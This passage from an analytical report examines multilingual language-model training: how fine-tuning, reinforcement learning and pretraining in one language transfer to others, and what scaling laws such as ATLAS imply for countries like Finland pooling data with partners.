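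Results on programming tasks also suggest that fine-tuning could not make up for what was missing from pretraining. xP3 contains programming tasks, but mT5's pretraining did not include code, and mT0 solved none of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test. BLOOM's pretraining included plenty of code, and BLOOMZ solved 12% of the problems at the first attempt.

Performance in a language also seems to depend on its share of the pretraining text. BLOOMZ did best on XNLI and XCOPA in languages such as English, French and Spanish, which each made up more than 10% of its pretraining text. The finetuning data, xP3, has similar language proportions, so these results can't separate the effect of pretraining text from that of finetuning tasks. But mT0 consistently beat BLOOMZ in Swahili, and Sutawika and colleagues suggest that mT5, the model mT0 was finetuned from, had seen relatively more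 Swahili in pretraining.

Learning from English examples how to answer a Swahili question is a useful kind of transfer, but English task data cannot replace a large collection of Swahili text.

It is harder to show that examples in other languages improve performance in English. Models fine-tuned on xP3 beat models fine-tuned on P3 even on English tasks, although less than half of xP3 is English. Sutawika and colleagues attribute this gain to the additional tasks and prompts in xP3. The comparison is therefore no evidence that an example helps English more because it is in French, but it suggests that pooling data across languages could help by adding kinds of task that nobody had collected before.

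Fine-tuning also made the models worse at writing. Most answers in xP3 are a sentence or less, and BLOOMZ learned to be brief. BLOOM solved 15.5% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt, compared with 12.1% for BLOOMZ and 6.1% for BLOOMZ-P3, whose fine-tuning examples had no code. A version with 7.1 billion parameters scored zero for translating long legal documents on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. Its score rose to 9 when the researchers forced it to write at least 768 tokens. Partners who pool task data therefore also share the habits that models learn from it, such as giving short answers.

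### Reinforcement learning in one language

Developers now teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. BLOOMZ was instead trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers that somebody else wrote.

The experiments below mostly use a method called GRPO. For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, often 8 or 16, and each gets a reward R, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training procedure then computes

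advantage of attempt i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. The training data need only contain problems and final answers, so a country could contribute a Greek exam paper with its answer key and no worked solutions.

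*Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods across languages. The researchers machine-translated English maths problems, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Base (a Chinese-developed model with 3 billion parameters) in one language at a time, and tested each version in several languages. The table gives average accuracy over ten languages on MGSM, a set of school maths problems, and over six on the harder MMath500.

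| Training language | MGSM, supervised | MGSM, reinforcement | MMath500, supervised | MMath500, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 31.8% | 31.8% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| English | 45.2% | 62.7% | 46.8% | 55.7% |
| Chinese | 46.9% | 66.0% | 39.8% | 61.3% |
| German | 46.3% | 71.5% | 30.6% | 61.4% |

Reinforcement learning gave higher averages than supervised fine-tuning in every case. With reinforcement learning, training on German problems gave better results than training on English ones, by 8.8 points on MGSM, and French and Japanese did almost as well as German. The German-trained model even scored higher on English problems than the English-trained one, 91.0% against 85.8%. With supervised fine-tuning, other languages had no such advantage over English.

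The ranking was the same for a second base model, SmolLM3-3B, which averaged 64.6% after training in English, 68.7% in Chinese and 69.9% in German. On a test of graduate-level science, the training language made almost no difference. Swahili hardly benefited from training in any of these languages, with Qwen's score rising from 7.3% to 15.9% at best. Again, a model seems to need reasonable competence in a language before task training in another can help.

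### Why German might beat English

Huang and colleagues found that their German-trained model, when given German problems, reasoned in a mix of English and German or in other languages. By their measure, none of its answers on MMath500 were consistently in German. They suggest that this freedom to choose languages lets a model use whichever one it reasons best in.

To test the idea, the researchers made the models keep to the language of the question. A prompt alone lowered the average from 61.4% to 60.5% for the German-trained model and from 61.3% to 53.7% for the Chinese-trained model. Adding a reward for language consistency lowered the German-trained model's average to 52.0%.

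The hypothesis could also explain why English did worse as a training language. The English-trained model answered 96% of German problems in German. It had practised only on English problems, so it had no need to learn to switch to English. If so, German data helps because problems in almost any language other than English teach a model to fall back on English, not because German teaches better reasoning.

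I doubt that keeping to German lowers performance as much as the fall to 52.0% suggests. The reward in that experiment was half for correctness and half for language, so a wrong answer in German still earned half of it. Such a reward can end up going largely to wrong answers. When Li, Li and colleagues (2026) added a language bonus of 30% in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, wrong attempts in the right language came to receive between 44% and 82% of the total reward.

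They then gave the bonus only for correct answers. Their model, Qwen3-4B, had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions in six languages. With the new reward, it reasoned in the requested language 99.8% of the time and solved 60.1% of competition problems in five languages other than English. When rewarded for correctness alone, it went back to reasoning in English and solved 60.5%.

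Supervised fine-tuning had reduced accuracy more, from 76.2% to 61.4%. But fine-tuning on English solutions alone hurt performance on English problems about as much, so mixing languages was probably not the cause.

These results matter to anyone who wants to check a model's work. Before Li and colleagues trained it, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved 94.3% of problems posed in Swedish, given 16 attempts at each, but never reasoned in Swedish. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tested three models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA in Greek, and none of 1,000 samples of reasoning was in Greek. After supervised fine-tuning in Greek, training with a reward for accuracy alone left 98.2% of the reasoning in Greek. That conflicts with Li and colleagues' result, and the two studies differ in too many ways to say why.

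### Broader tests

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, confirm the advantage of reinforcement learning but not how large it is for other languages. They used 1,000 maths problems and a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning in English left average accuracy over eleven languages unchanged at about 51% and reduced it from 27.4% to 22.1% in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Reinforcement learning on the same problems raised the two figures to 54.2% and 29.5%. Training in Chinese instead of English gave an eleven-language average of 55.0%, less than one point higher.

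They also compared thirteen published reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. Those trained by reinforcement learning generally did better across languages, but the models also differ in their data and starting points, so this is weaker evidence than the 7-billion-parameter run.

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, mostly at Apple, ran the widest controlled test in *GRPO Beyond English* (2026). They trained nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters separately in each of eleven languages, using puzzles that a program can generate without limit. In the runs below, they rewarded every model for reasoning in English, whatever the language of the puzzle. The figures are average gains, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the kinds used in training.

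| Language tested | Trained in that language | Trained in the best other language | Trained in English | Trained in all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | +25.6 | +24.6 (Spanish) | +21.8 | +23.2 |
| German | +26.4 | +24.7 (Spanish) | +22.9 | +23.9 |
| Telugu | +31.2 | +23.1 (Bengali) | +18.9 | +22.6 |
| Swahili | +32.2 | +20.5 (Telugu) | +17.3 | +20.7 |

French speakers get 96% of the gain when the training puzzles are in Spanish instead of French. For Swahili speakers, the best substitute language gives 64%. The last column shows displacement, because the joint run was the same length as the others and each language got about an eleventh of it. Swahili speakers would have gained 11.5 points more from a run in Swahili alone.

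Training on English gave slightly worse results than training on German, by about one point on average over the eleven languages. When every model reasoned in English, whatever its training language, most of the 8.8-point gap that Huang and colleagues found disappeared. This would be expected if their gap came from learning to switch, though the models and tasks also differ.

Training in the test language lost most of its advantage on kinds of puzzle that were not in the training set. Training in Swahili improved Swahili scores by 7.4 points, compared with 6.6 for training in Bengali. Training on Russian or Thai puzzles gave slightly better results in French than training on French puzzles. Part of the large Swahili advantage in the table may therefore come from familiarity with how particular puzzles are worded in Swahili.

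The same experiments support the modest reading of BLOOMZ. On easy maths, training raised the Qwen3 base models' scores by 50 to 61 points in the training language and almost as much in others. Versions of Qwen3 that Alibaba had already trained to reason gained only 1 to 4 points. Most of the improvement seems to have come from bringing out what the base models could nearly do, and more puzzles in any language add little after that.

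### Where the results disagree

Researchers disagree about whether training in one language helps related languages more. *Think Natively* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning on French helped Portuguese, Spanish and English more, while training on Japanese helped Chinese and Vietnamese more. Korean gained nothing from either, which the paper links to its separate family and script. But in Dobler and colleagues' experiments, Korean improved by 8 to 10 points on new kinds of puzzle, as much as any other language, even though no model was trained on it.

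Training without English does not always work either. *IRIS* (2026) reports that accuracy stagnated or fell when a model trained on Hindi or Marathi alone, and rose steadily once the researchers added English problems. The results in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, by contrast, suggest that English is the worst choice.

Dobler and colleagues saw something similar on hard maths. Qwen3-8B, already trained to reason, lost an average of 14 points in the language of training and 18 in others, across the eleven training languages. Training on English puzzles mostly prevented the loss, and mixing English with ten other languages helped less. Training Qwen3 models on Swahili or Telugu also badly damaged their performance on puzzles with English content, while their scores in the training language held up. A country could miss such damage if it tested a model only in its own language.

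Dobler and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They used the same settings throughout, so better settings might avoid some of these losses. None of the controlled comparisons of training languages here used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are much larger and have had far more training of this kind, and nobody outside the companies can repeat the experiment on them.

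### What Greek task data is worth to Finland

Greek maths problems should be compared with the English problems and machine translations that Finland can get for free. Yang and colleagues measured what a second language adds when the number of training examples stays fixed. Doubling the English problems gave an average of 55.8% over eleven languages, while combining the original English problems with their Russian translations gave 57.9%. Replacing Russian with Bengali, German or Chinese changed the result only modestly.

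Training on translations of the same problems also worked better than training on different problems in each language. Yang and colleagues think that seeing one problem in two languages helps the model connect the languages. This weakens the case for pooling, because partners would normally bring different problems. Finland could produce parallel data by translating an English set into Finnish, without needing any data from Greece.

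Finnish examples should then come before foreign ones. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned on worked solutions translated into a single language. The Swahili version was about 18% behind the French, German, Spanish and Chinese versions when trained on about 100 million tokens, and 7% behind with about 10 billion. The examples were translations, so producing them mainly took computing power, and the quality of translation into a small language is the limiting factor.

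Greek data would be more useful if it covered tasks that English collections lack, such as applying for a Greek permit or summarising a Greek court ruling. xP3 shows that new kinds of task can help even in English. But the benefit to Finland depends on how much Finnish and Greek tasks have in common, and the evidence on local matters is discouraging. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that training on English reasoning improves maths in many languages but carries over poorly to cultural common sense, even in English.

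So for maths and similar skills, I expect a partner's task data to be worth little more to Finland than a good translation of an English dataset. Finnish text is harder to replace, because these methods work best in languages the base model already handles well.

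## Ten thousand small models, and foreign text priced in native tokens

If Finnish text is hard to replace, the next question is how much Greek text would make up for a shortage of it. Conneau and colleagues' results can't be used to work this out, because a gain of five points on XNLI does not convert into an amount of text. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) worked out such a conversion in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* They trained more than 10,000 small models on 252 languages and measured the effect of foreign text in native-token equivalents. Adding foreign text slightly improved performance in languages with very little text and badly hurt it in languages with plenty. Later experiments with larger models contradict part of the second result.

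### Turning a score into an amount of text

Chang and colleagues first trained 1,989 models, each on a single language, to predict the next token. Each model was trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens, depending on how much text the language had. All 252 languages had enough for the smallest amount, but only 28 for the largest. The models came in three sizes, from 4.6 million to 29.5 million parameters.

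The researchers scored each model on 500,000 held-out tokens, relative to a baseline, which was the smallest model trained on 1 million tokens of the same language:

score = mean log₂ P(token | model) − mean log₂ P(token | baseline)

A score of 1 means that the model has half the baseline's perplexity. For each language and model size, they then fitted a curve,

score = c − a · x^(−b)

where x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of training tokens (6 for a million, 9 for a billion). Many languages had only one or two measured points, too few to fit a, b and c, so Chang and colleagues borrowed typical values from the 28 languages with the most text.

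The last step is to read the curve backwards. If a multilingual model gets a score of s in the target language, then

equivalent native tokens = 10^x, with x = (a / (c − s))^(1/b)

Suppose a model trained on 1 million native and 100 million foreign tokens reaches the score that the curve gives for 1.33 million native tokens. The foreign text was then worth 0.33 million native tokens, which is its native-token equivalent. If the model scores worse than one trained on the native text alone, the equivalent is negative.

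These estimates are rough. When Chang and colleagues hid some of the measured points and estimated them from the rest, the typical error was about a factor of two. The test was harsh because the hidden points were at least a factor of ten away from the others, a larger gap than the main results have to cover. They also forced each curve through the score of the model trained only on native text, so a poor fit could not create a gain or loss by itself. Still, the averages over many languages are more reliable than the estimate for any one language.

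### A fixed tokeniser for each target language

Each of the 8,454 multilingual models had one target language. Chang and colleagues added equal amounts of text in ten other languages, for a total of 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion added tokens.

A joint tokeniser would have spoiled the comparison, as it did for Telugu in Pulipaka's experiment, so Chang and colleagues built one tokeniser per target language and used it in every model with that target. The ten added languages shared a second tokeniser. A model trained on Finnish alone and a model trained on Finnish and ten other languages therefore split a Finnish sentence in the same places, and their scores can differ only because they assign different probabilities to the same tokens.

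This also rules out one explanation of the curse of multilinguality, that multilingual models do worse because a shared tokeniser splits each language badly. However, each model gives a fair score in only one language. Giving all 252 languages their own tokens in a single model would have taken a vocabulary of about 8 million tokens, and a billion parameters just to store it.

Each model was trained on its native text the same number of times with or without added foreign text (20 times for 1 million tokens, twice for 1 billion), and on the foreign text once. Since the foreign text displaced no native text, any harm it caused came from interference.

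### What the foreign text bought and what it cost

The table gives average results for the largest multilingual models, which had about 45 million parameters.

| Native text | Foreign text added | Performs like | Worth of the foreign text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 100 million, similar languages | 1.33 million native tokens | +0.33 million |
| 1 million tokens | 100 million, dissimilar languages | 1.22 million | +0.22 million |
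| 1 million tokens | 1 billion, similar languages | 1.22 million | +0.22 million |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion, similar languages | 0.37 billion | −0.63 billion |

In the best case, about 300 foreign tokens replaced one native token. Ten times as much foreign text replaced fewer native tokens in total, so the ratio rose to about 4,500 to one. Adding only 10 million foreign tokens made almost no difference.

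For a language that already had a billion tokens, each foreign token did as much harm as removing 0.63 native ones. The model with foreign text trained for 50% more steps than the model without it but performed worse.

Between these extremes, adding a billion foreign tokens worsened results for languages with 10 million native tokens, except in the largest models, and for languages with 100 million at every model size. Finnish and Greek are both among the 28 languages with a full billion tokens. Taken at face value, the results therefore suggest that neither Finland nor Greece should pool its data, although Chang and colleagues always added ten languages rather than just one.

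### Which languages to add

Chang and colleagues chose the ten languages by similarity in grammar, geography and vocabulary, taking either the most or the least similar. Grammar mattered most. For languages with 1 million native tokens and 100 million foreign ones, similarity in syntax (how a language builds sentences) accounted for 24.2% of the variance in scores, and adding the other two measures raised that only to 26.4%. Syntactic similarity may partly stand in for family relationship, since related languages tend to have similar grammar.

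When the target language had 100 million tokens or more, adding text from similar languages did slightly more harm than adding text from dissimilar ones. The difference was statistically significant in seven of twelve comparisons. Chang and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The advice to pool data with similar languages therefore applies only to languages with little text.

Even there, relatedness may matter less when a model learns the languages one after the other. In *Measuring Cross-lingual Transfer in Bytes*, de Souza, Almeida and colleagues (2024) trained models with 65 million parameters on about 6 billion bytes of English, Russian or Chinese and then on 6 million bytes of another language. When that language was Finnish, training on English first helped as much as 77 million bytes of Finnish text would have, compared with 51 million for Russian and 50 million for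 Chinese. None of the three is related to Finnish. About 80 bytes of English thus replaced one byte of Finnish, a much better rate than Chang and colleagues found, perhaps because the model could forget English.

Foroutan and colleagues tested the effect of language relatedness in larger models, with 1.1 billion parameters. They trained the models on a group of Slavic languages and a group of languages written in Cyrillic script, and added English, Russian or both. English and Russian helped about equally until they made up half of the training text. From 60% upwards, when little text in the other languages remained, Russian was slightly better. Mixing the two gave the best results, so a country may not have to choose between text from a partner with a related language and free English text.

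### Did the models simply run out of room?

The main objection to Chang and colleagues' result is that their models were small. The largest had 45 million parameters, a sixth as many as the smaller version of XLM-R. Most of these were in the vocabulary embeddings, whose parameter count is the number of tokens times the length of each token's embedding. That left only about 13 million parameters for the rest of the model, which had to handle eleven languages.

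The results of Chang and colleagues suggest that limited model capacity was the problem. In the smallest models, the best gain for a language with 1 million tokens was 12% instead of 33%, and the loss for a language with 1 billion was 88% instead of 63%. They acknowledged that larger models would be less likely to hit these limits, but expected a model with enough capacity for tens of high-resource languages to be "far too large to be practical".

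In two recent experiments on other kinds of model, small models also had trouble with many languages. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) deals with one narrow task, rewriting informal spellings in standard form. The best number of languages for a fixed-size model averaged between two and three, and performance fell beyond that whether or not the total amount of training text grew. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) covers models that read text as images and so need no tokeniser. With training text and computation per language held constant, adding languages lowered scores in the original ones. A larger model recovered the whole loss and beat even the English-only model in English.

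In Jeha and colleagues' experiment with ordinary language models, the benefit of adding English to Arabic training data grew with model size. They used 200 million Arabic tokens, an amount between Chang and colleagues' 100 million and 1 billion token categories. In both categories, adding a billion foreign tokens always did harm. English brought no gain at 150 million parameters either, but larger models trained on both languages performed as if they had 2.1 times as much Arabic at 380 million parameters, 2.6 times at 600 million and 3.2 times at 1.43 billion.

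The last estimate is probably too high. When Jeha and colleagues trained a model of that size on 500 million tokens of Arabic alone, 2.5 times the original amount, it already had a lower loss than the mixed model. Such errors are expected when a fitted curve is used to convert scores into tokens. Mixing still clearly helped at this size, whereas it had hurt the much smaller models.

Replacing one Arabic token still took around 300 English tokens. The best mixture for the largest model was about 10% Arabic, so up to 87 billion tokens of English replaced fewer than 300 million of Arabic. This ratio hardly matters when the foreign text is English, which is free and available in huge amounts, but few other languages could supply as much.

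Some of the benefit comes from reusing the native text more often. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 experiments for *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, some with limited German, French or Swahili text and unlimited English. When a model trains on one small collection alone, repeated text is almost as useful as new text for about four passes, after which each pass helps less. With fresh English mixed in, the best number of passes rose to between 15 and 20 in the longer runs. Chang and colleagues used the same number of passes with and without foreign text, so their 33% may understate what a better training schedule could achieve.

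### Four hundred languages in a larger model

Foroutan and colleagues tested the curse directly by training models with 3 billion parameters, about 65 times as many as Chang and colleagues' largest model had. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English. The other 60 billion came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 languages with the most text.

They divided those 60 billion tokens among the languages in two ways. First, they gave each language a share proportional to the amount of text available in it. Then they flattened that distribution with an exponent of about 0.3, the value XLM-R's developers reported, so that languages with less text got a larger share.

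| Languages besides English | English loss, proportional | Tokens for the 25 largest | English loss, flattened | Tokens for the 25 largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 60 billion | 2.675 | 60 billion |
| 50 | 2.678 | 56 billion | 2.681 | 40 billion |
| 100 | 2.682 | 55 billion | 2.687 | 31 billion |
| 200 | 2.680 | 55 billion | 2.696 | 25 billion |
| 400 | 2.678 | 55 billion | 2.707 | 22 billion |

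With proportional shares, going from 25 to 400 languages had no effect on English. But the 375 additional languages received only about 5 billion tokens between them, and the smallest 200 of those received roughly 10 million. With so little training data, the added languages took up hardly any of the model's capacity.

The flattened runs are a better test, because the additional languages received 38 billion tokens. English loss rose steadily, by 0.032 in all, which makes perplexity about 3% higher, a small increase in exchange for 375 languages. English had 40 billion tokens throughout, so displacement cannot explain the rise. Foroutan and colleagues blame noisy text in the smallest languages, which appears much more often in training after flattening.

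Loss on the 25 largest languages rose more in the flattened runs, by up to about 0.1, but the amount of text in those languages had also shrunk by almost two-thirds. The increase was smaller when Foroutan and colleagues added new languages while keeping the amount of text in the existing ones constant.

I put little weight on the benchmark scores from these runs. With 25 languages, the proportional and flattened splits of the text gave almost the same English loss, yet the proportional model averaged 50.1% on English tests and the flattened one 43.2%. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefited from the larger amounts of German and French in the proportional run, but then that run should also have had a lower English loss.

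A more serious gap is that they did not train a model on the 40 billion English tokens alone. Without that baseline, the table can't show what English lost or gained from sharing a model with 25 other languages, only what happens to English when more languages are added to those 25.

### Which conclusions fall

Foroutan and colleagues' other experiment is more relevant to Finland and Greece. Raising the amount of English from 22 to 134 billion tokens barely changed the average loss on 29 other languages. The models were trained on 2.7 billion tokens of Finnish and 3.1 billion of Greek, so both languages were high-resource by Chang and colleagues' standard, as were nearly all the others. In Chang and colleagues' models, adding one billion foreign tokens did as much harm as removing most of the native text.

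At the upper end, Foroutan and colleagues' 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on about 200 tokens per parameter, compared with about 65 for Chang and colleagues' largest models in the worst case above. Training on fewer tokens per parameter therefore does not explain why Foroutan and colleagues' results differ.

So Chang and colleagues' conclusion that adding foreign text will consistently hurt a high-resource language holds for models with tens of millions of parameters, but not for those with one to three billion. Their forecast that a model for tens of high-resource languages would be impractically large also looks wrong, since models with one to three billion parameters are now considered small. Longpre and colleagues, too, find only a mild penalty from limited capacity, partly offset by transfer.

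The other findings still stand. Foroutan and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with 1 million native tokens, so they neither confirm nor refute the 33% gain. They also accept that model capacity is limited. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) describes the two studies as compatible, with the curse mainly affecting small models.

In *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, Foroutan and colleagues found that single-language models generally stayed ahead of joint models of the same size. They did not show that a Finnish model gains from Greek data, or that a joint model matches a Finnish-only one.

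Part of that lead may come from differences in text quality. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) compares English–French models with single-language ones. When both languages had translations of the same text, and so text of similar quality, the bilingual model matched the single-language models after enough training. With ordinary web text, better filtering reduced the gap to 1%.

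Better foreign text can also help the other language more. *UberWeb* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, describes models with 3 billion parameters trained half on English and half on another language. Improving only the English half raised scores in every other language tested except Bengali. In *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language* (2024), Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues found similar gains, but only for languages close to English. A well-edited Greek archive might therefore help a Finnish model more than the same amount of Greek web text, though nobody has tested that pair.

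The clearest gains for a high-resource language come from fine-tuning, where the extra examples are few and the model already knows the languages. In Dhaliwal and colleagues' experiments, adding a second language to English examples improved English results in 75% of configurations, with a median gain of 3.4% in maths. For pretraining at a few billion parameters, the evidence so far supports the claim that adding other languages does little or no harm to high-resource ones, but not that it helps them.

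### Large models with too little of a language

A large multilingual model can still be a poor choice for a low-resource language, because its developers may have trained it on almost no text in that language. BLOOM's 1.61 terabytes of training data contained 0.07 megabytes of Akan, a language with about 8 million speakers. In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) trained separate models for 350 languages, each with at most 125 million parameters and at most a gigabyte of text. In 98 of 204 languages, these small models predicted text better than all four multilingual models they were compared with, which had between 4.5 and 10 billion parameters. In 20 of BLOOM's 46 languages, even a table of how often one token follows another did better than the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM.

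The small models also did slightly better on grammar than the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, with 78.8% against 78.0%. On reasoning, they scored close to chance. They averaged 52.3% on a test of choosing the right ending for a story, where guessing gives 50% and Gemma scored 58.5%.

All these multilingual models are old or small by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best ones today. But it shows that a language gains little from being included in a large joint model if it gets almost none of the training. A country with a small language would need its partners to agree on a minimum share of the training for that language.

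## ATLAS and the scaling laws for mixing languages

Each experiment so far measured the effect of foreign text in models of a few sizes, with a few amounts of data. A country planning a different model can use a scaling law to estimate the effect there. Researchers fit a formula to many training runs and use it to predict the loss of a run nobody has done yet.

The largest public study of this kind for multilingual models is ATLAS, which Longpre and colleagues from Google and several American universities released in October 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. Its 774 training runs cover models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages. On average, a model trained half on another language needed slightly more text in the target language than a model trained on the target language alone. But ATLAS also estimates that a model with 40% more parameters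 can serve four times as many languages with a third less text in each. These results are compatible because only the second allows the model to grow.

### Which text counts as data?

Most scaling laws build on one known as Chinchilla, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is due to limited data. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to real training runs.

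The formula has only one variable for the amount of data. If Finland trains a model on Finnish and Greek and wants to predict its loss on Finnish, it can enter the total number of tokens, which assumes a Greek token helps as much as a Finnish one, or only the number of Finnish tokens, which assumes the Greek ones don't help at all.

He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, got around this by grouping languages into families. They trained more than 100 models, with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 23 languages in five groups. Their law for family i is

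L_i = (E_i + A_i/N^α_i + B_i/D^β_i) · p_i^(−γ_i)

where D is all the training text and p_i is the family's share of it. The exponent γ_i runs from 0.068 for the Germanic languages to 0.131 for the Indic ones, so halving a family's share raises its loss by about 5% and 10% respectively. What the rest of the text consists of makes no difference.

To test that assumption, He and colleagues held the Romance languages at 20% or 50% of the text and varied the proportions of Germanic and Slavic text in the rest. The loss on Romance languages barely changed. When they split the Indic languages between two groups, more text in one group did lower the loss in the other.

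The Romance test is weaker than it looks, because if Germanic and Slavic text were equally useful to a Romance language, swapping one for the other would also change nothing. The grouping is also loose, since the "Indic" family includes Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, which are Dravidian and unrelated to Hindi.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, found a clear counterexample to He and colleagues' law. They trained two models with 684 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each, half of them Chinese. One model's data was 49.5% Spanish and 0.5% Japanese, and the other's had those shares swapped. Neither language belongs to the same family as Chinese, so the law predicts the same Chinese loss for both models. The model with more Japanese did much better in Chinese, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the vocabulary that Japanese and Chinese share. In further runs, they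 fixed Chinese at 5% and varied the other two languages, and the law explained none of the variation in Chinese loss.

### Effective data

Longpre and colleagues keep the Chinchilla formula but replace D with an amount of "effective data":

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

D_eff = S(D_native) + Σ τ_i · S(D_i) + τ_other · S(D_other)

D_eff has three parts: text in the target language, text in a few source languages, each with its own weight τ_i, and all the remaining text, which shares one weight. A weight of 0.2 would mean that ten billion tokens in a source language help as much as two billion in the target language, and a negative weight would mean that they do harm. For each target, the researchers chose the three source languages that appeared with it most often in the training mixtures.

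The function S discounts repetition. If a language has U tokens of unique text, S(D) equals D until the model has gone through all of it once. After that,

S(D) = U · [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ]

so each further pass adds less than the one before. With λ = 0.1, to take an invented value, four passes count as 3.6, and no number of passes counts as more than 11.

To compare scaling laws, Longpre and colleagues fitted each law to some of their runs and tested it on others. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. The scores are averages over eight languages.

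| Law | Randomly chosen runs | Largest models | New mixtures of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.64 | −0.99 | 0.61 |
| He and colleagues | 0.67 | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, native text only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS, native and all other text | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS, with separate weights for three languages | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Most of the improvement comes from counting the text in other languages, with a single weight for all of it. Distinguishing between those languages helps only on mixtures unlike the ones used to fit the law, where it raises R² from 0.66 to 0.82.

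The law from He and colleagues fails badly on the largest models, and its form may be part of the reason. It multiplies the whole loss, including E, by a penalty for having a small share of the training text. By their figures, a language family such as Romance would always have a loss about 20% higher with a tenth of the text than with all of it, however large the model or long the training. That is hard to believe for a model that could train on unlimited text in every language.

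### What a foreign token is worth

The weights τ start from the bilingual transfer score, (2d − T)/d, where d is the single-language model's training tokens and T (σ in the paper) is the total that a half-and-half bilingual model needs to match its loss. Longpre and colleagues used models with 2 billion parameters and set d at 42 billion. The score can also be written as

BTS = 2 − T/d

Converting it into the worth of a foreign token takes one more step. The bilingual model trained on T/2 tokens in each language. If a foreign token is worth τ native ones, its effective data is (T/2)(1 + τ), and this must equal d because the two models have the same loss. So T/d = 2/(1 + τ), and therefore

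τ = BTS/(2 − BTS)

This assumes that a foreign token is worth the same throughout training. The result resembles the native-token equivalents that Chang and colleagues calculated, but it is for models about 45 times as large.

| BTS | Total tokens the bilingual model needs | Of these, in the target language | Worth of a foreign token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 billion | 21 billion | 1 native token |
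| 0.5 | 63 billion | 31.5 billion | 0.33 |
| 0 | 84 billion | 42 billion | 0 |
| −0.23 | 94 billion | 47 billion | −0.10 |
| −0.39 | 100 billion | 50 billion | −0.16 |

The last two rows show the averages that Longpre and colleagues report for language pairs that share a script and pairs that do not. At these averages, adding ten billion tokens of foreign text does as much harm as removing 1.0 billion and 1.6 billion tokens of native text, respectively.

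These averages need some care because the paper calls its plotted scores "normalized" without saying how, and its appendix mentions normalisation only for other quantities. If the researchers had rescaled the scores to average zero, the means for pairs that share a script and pairs that don't could not both be negative, since the two groups cover every pair. In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) read the scores off the plot and also treat them as ordinary transfer scores. The conversion is therefore probably sound, but it gives only a rough average.

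The score also omits one disadvantage of pooling, because both models in each comparison used the same multilingual vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. In separate runs, Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on one language needed less computation to reach a given loss when their vocabulary was also made for that language. A Finnish model with a Finnish tokeniser would therefore be a stronger baseline than the one used for these scores.

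### The transfer matrix

Longpre and colleagues publish scores for every pairing of 38 languages, 1,444 in all, but they measured only a small part of these directly. They give the number of measured pairs as 80 in one part of the paper and 90 in another. These pairs are all among ten languages with a fair amount of text: English, Russian, Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese and Hindi.

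The researchers estimated the remaining transfer scores from experiments that needed less compute. Starting from a model already trained on 420 languages, they continued training it on one language at a time and recorded how the loss changed in all the others. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the measured transfer scores from those changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.85 on measured pairs held out of the fitting.

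That is a good result for the ten languages, but it is little evidence about small ones, which have no measured pairs to check the estimates against. In the matrix, for instance, Urdu and Pashto suffer or cause interference when paired with any other language. This might be true, or the estimates might be unreliable for languages with little text. Finnish and Greek are also not among the ten.

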